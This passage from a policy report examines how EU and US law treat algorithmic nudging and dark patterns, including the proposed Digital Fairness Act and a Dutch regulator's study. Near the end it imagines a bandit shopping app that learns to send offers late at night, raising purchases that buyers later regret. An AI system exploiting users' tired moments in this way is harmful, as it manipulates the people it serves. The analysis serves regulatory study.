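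Article 38 lets users opt out of personalisation, but the feed they get instead may still adapt. A feed that shows everyone the most-clicked posts uses no profiling, yet its order changes as people respond, like the song list in Salganik and colleagues' experiment. Platforms can also make the profiled feed the default. Because Facebook and Instagram kept switching users back to the profiled feed, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta in October 2025 to let Dutch users keep their choice of a feed without profiling, and Meta appealed.

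The Commission has started to enforce the Digital Services Act's rules on design. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy a blue checkmark that suggested X had verified the account. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't properly assessed or reduced the risks of its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The TikTok case is closer to unintended nudging, because the largest platforms must look for harmful effects of their systems, whether intended or not.

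### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would ban interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" on any company's website or app. Because of the word "likely", an authority wouldn't have to show that the interface had actually deceived a customer. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the ban would close a gap left by the Digital Services Act.

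The proposal also bans ten specific dark patterns. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The ban on repeated attempts targets the kind of persistence that Mills calls the burden of avoidance. An authority could enforce it by counting requests, without asking why the system made them. But an adaptive system could vary its wording and timing, so enforcement would depend largely on when two different messages count as the same request.

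Another proposed change would bring time-maximising feeds more clearly within consumer law. The directive protects people's "transactional decisions". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would explicitly include continuing to use a service among these decisions. A video app that keeps people watching could therefore break the law even if it sells them nothing.

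Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children, would be the first EU laws to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let adults switch off features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, expects the switches to become as tiresome as cookie banners. The evidence on defaults supports the critics, since most people will probably never use the switches.

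The American think tank ITIF (2026) makes the opposite criticism, calling addictive design a made-up category. It argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a test of "excessive" use might also apply to books and television. This is a reasonable objection to the word "addictive", but a weaker one to the off switch, because people who aren't addicted may also want to stop an app from playing the next video.

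The proposal does less about adaptive systems that find people's weak moments. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that anyone can become vulnerable online through exhaustion, loneliness or money worries. The proposed text recognises personal circumstances only when they are "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and ordinary late-night tiredness probably isn't grave enough. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the published proposal's article on advertising. That article restricts only the profiling of minors and profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation.

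All of this may change, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in major cross-border cases.

### A financial regulator's approach

Regulators can also set expectations for a single industry before problems become common. *Hyperpersonalisation* (2025), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, examined how banks, investment firms and crypto companies adapt their apps and websites to each customer. It found that most firms do so only crudely. For example, a bank might show a banner for investment accounts only to customers with at least €30,000. Firms usually choose messages from a library of standard texts and rarely personalise the timing.

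The firms mostly use generative AI for customer service and internal work. Some are trying it for advertisements and messages, but staff write the prompts and decide which results to publish. Firms told AFM that they couldn't yet fully rely on AI-generated content. They also worried that personalised suggestions might legally count as financial advice, which would bring stricter rules. Most of the firms plan to personalise more, but AFM spoke to only a select group, so its findings may not describe the whole Dutch market.

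The AFM wants firms to avoid personalisation that doesn't serve the customer, and never to put commercial interests first when setting an algorithm's objective. It also wants them to monitor outcomes, including harm to "aspects not captured by the algorithm", and to let customers turn off personalisation for each use at any time. This approach suits unintended nudging well because it covers an algorithm's unintended effects as well as its objective. However, these are expectations rather than new law, and a firm could meet them in good faith but still miss the harm because it measured the wrong outcomes.

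### The United States

The United States has no federal law on AI nudging. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices even when a company didn't intend to deceive or harm anyone. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

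A company's knowledge can still affect the penalty. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. The FTC can obtain civil penalties under this act only if the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty, to settle FTC allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult.

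California has the clearest rule on unintended dark patterns. Under its privacy law, consent doesn't count if a company obtained it through an interface with the "substantial effect" of impairing people's choice. The company's intent is relevant but not decisive under the state's regulations. An interface can be a dark pattern even if the company didn't mean to impair choice, provided it learned of the effect and didn't fix it. Deliberate ignorance of the effect also counts against the company. This is a sensible way to treat a nudge that an algorithm found, but the rule covers only privacy choices, such as agreeing to the sale of personal data.

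California and New York went further for children in 2024, passing laws that bar social media companies from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The laws define such a feed mainly as one that uses data about the user to select or rank posts, so a regulator needn't prove that anyone became addicted or that the company wanted them to. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it restricts feeds of maths lessons as well as feeds of dieting videos.

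Companies have challenged the California law as a restriction on free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand while the case continued, and Meta, Google and TikTok filed new challenges that November. Until 2027, the California restriction applies only if the company actually knows that a user is a minor. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state attorney general issues final rules, and draft rules came out in September 2025. The New York law would also ban notifications about these feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent.

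### A shopping app that learns to sell at night

Imagine a shopping app whose bandit chooses when to send each user an offer. Its reward is a purchase. Nobody tells it to target tired people, but it learns that late offers sell more. While exploring, it has sent offers at random times, with these results:

| Result | 7 p.m. | 11:30 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Offers sent | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Purchases | 2,000 | 3,000 |
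| Purchases the buyer later regrets | 200 | 1,100 |

The later time produces 1,000 more purchases and 900 more regretted ones. As with the savings app, the random timing would give a regulator strong evidence that the late offers caused the extra purchases, and most of that evidence would be in the company's log. Regret is harder to measure because the app records purchases and returns but not how people feel, so a regulator might have to survey buyers from both groups.

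Proving the effect is only part of the case:

| Rule | What else would a regulator have to prove? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique, an impaired decision and significant harm | Most users lose little money |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploitation of age, disability or a social or economic situation, and significant harm | Tiredness isn't on the list |
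| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | That the app is a platform and consumer law doesn't already cover the practice | Consumer law probably does |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A lack of professional diligence, or undue pressure on buyers | Choosing a good time to advertise is normal |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10, if adopted | An interface likely to manipulate consumers or distort their decisions | The timing of a message may not count as part of an interface |
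| US FTC Act, Section 5 | Substantial injury that buyers can't reasonably avoid and benefits don't outweigh | Buyers can ignore the offer |

If each purchase costs €40, one regretted purchase isn't significant harm under the AI Act. But a user who makes two a week spends €4,160 a year, which could be serious for someone on a low income. A regulator would therefore do better to look at the users who buy most often at night than at the average user. If the bandit had also learned to send more late offers to people in severe debt, paragraph 1(b) might apply too.

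Small losses are less of an obstacle in the United States, because the FTC can treat minor harm to many people as a substantial injury. The company would argue that users can mute notifications and return what they buy. That defence is strong if both take a few seconds, but much weaker if the mute setting is hard to find or returns cost €10. Even if the FTC won, it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone, so the likely result would be an order to stop.

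For now, the directive is probably the regulator's best option in the EU, because it requires neither intent nor significant harm. The regulator would still have to explain why this timing is unfair, since shops have always advertised when people are likely to buy. The best answer is that buyers regret 90% of the extra purchases, so the late offers succeed almost entirely by reaching people when they choose badly.

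The company's response to the figures would also matter. If an analyst reported the regretted purchases and managers kept the policy, the word "purposefully" in the AI Act would be much less of an obstacle to holding the company liable. A rule that requires knowledge would be harder to enforce against a company that never measured regret. This gives companies a reason not to measure it, unless the law also requires them to monitor outcomes or, like California's privacy rules, counts deliberate ignorance against them.
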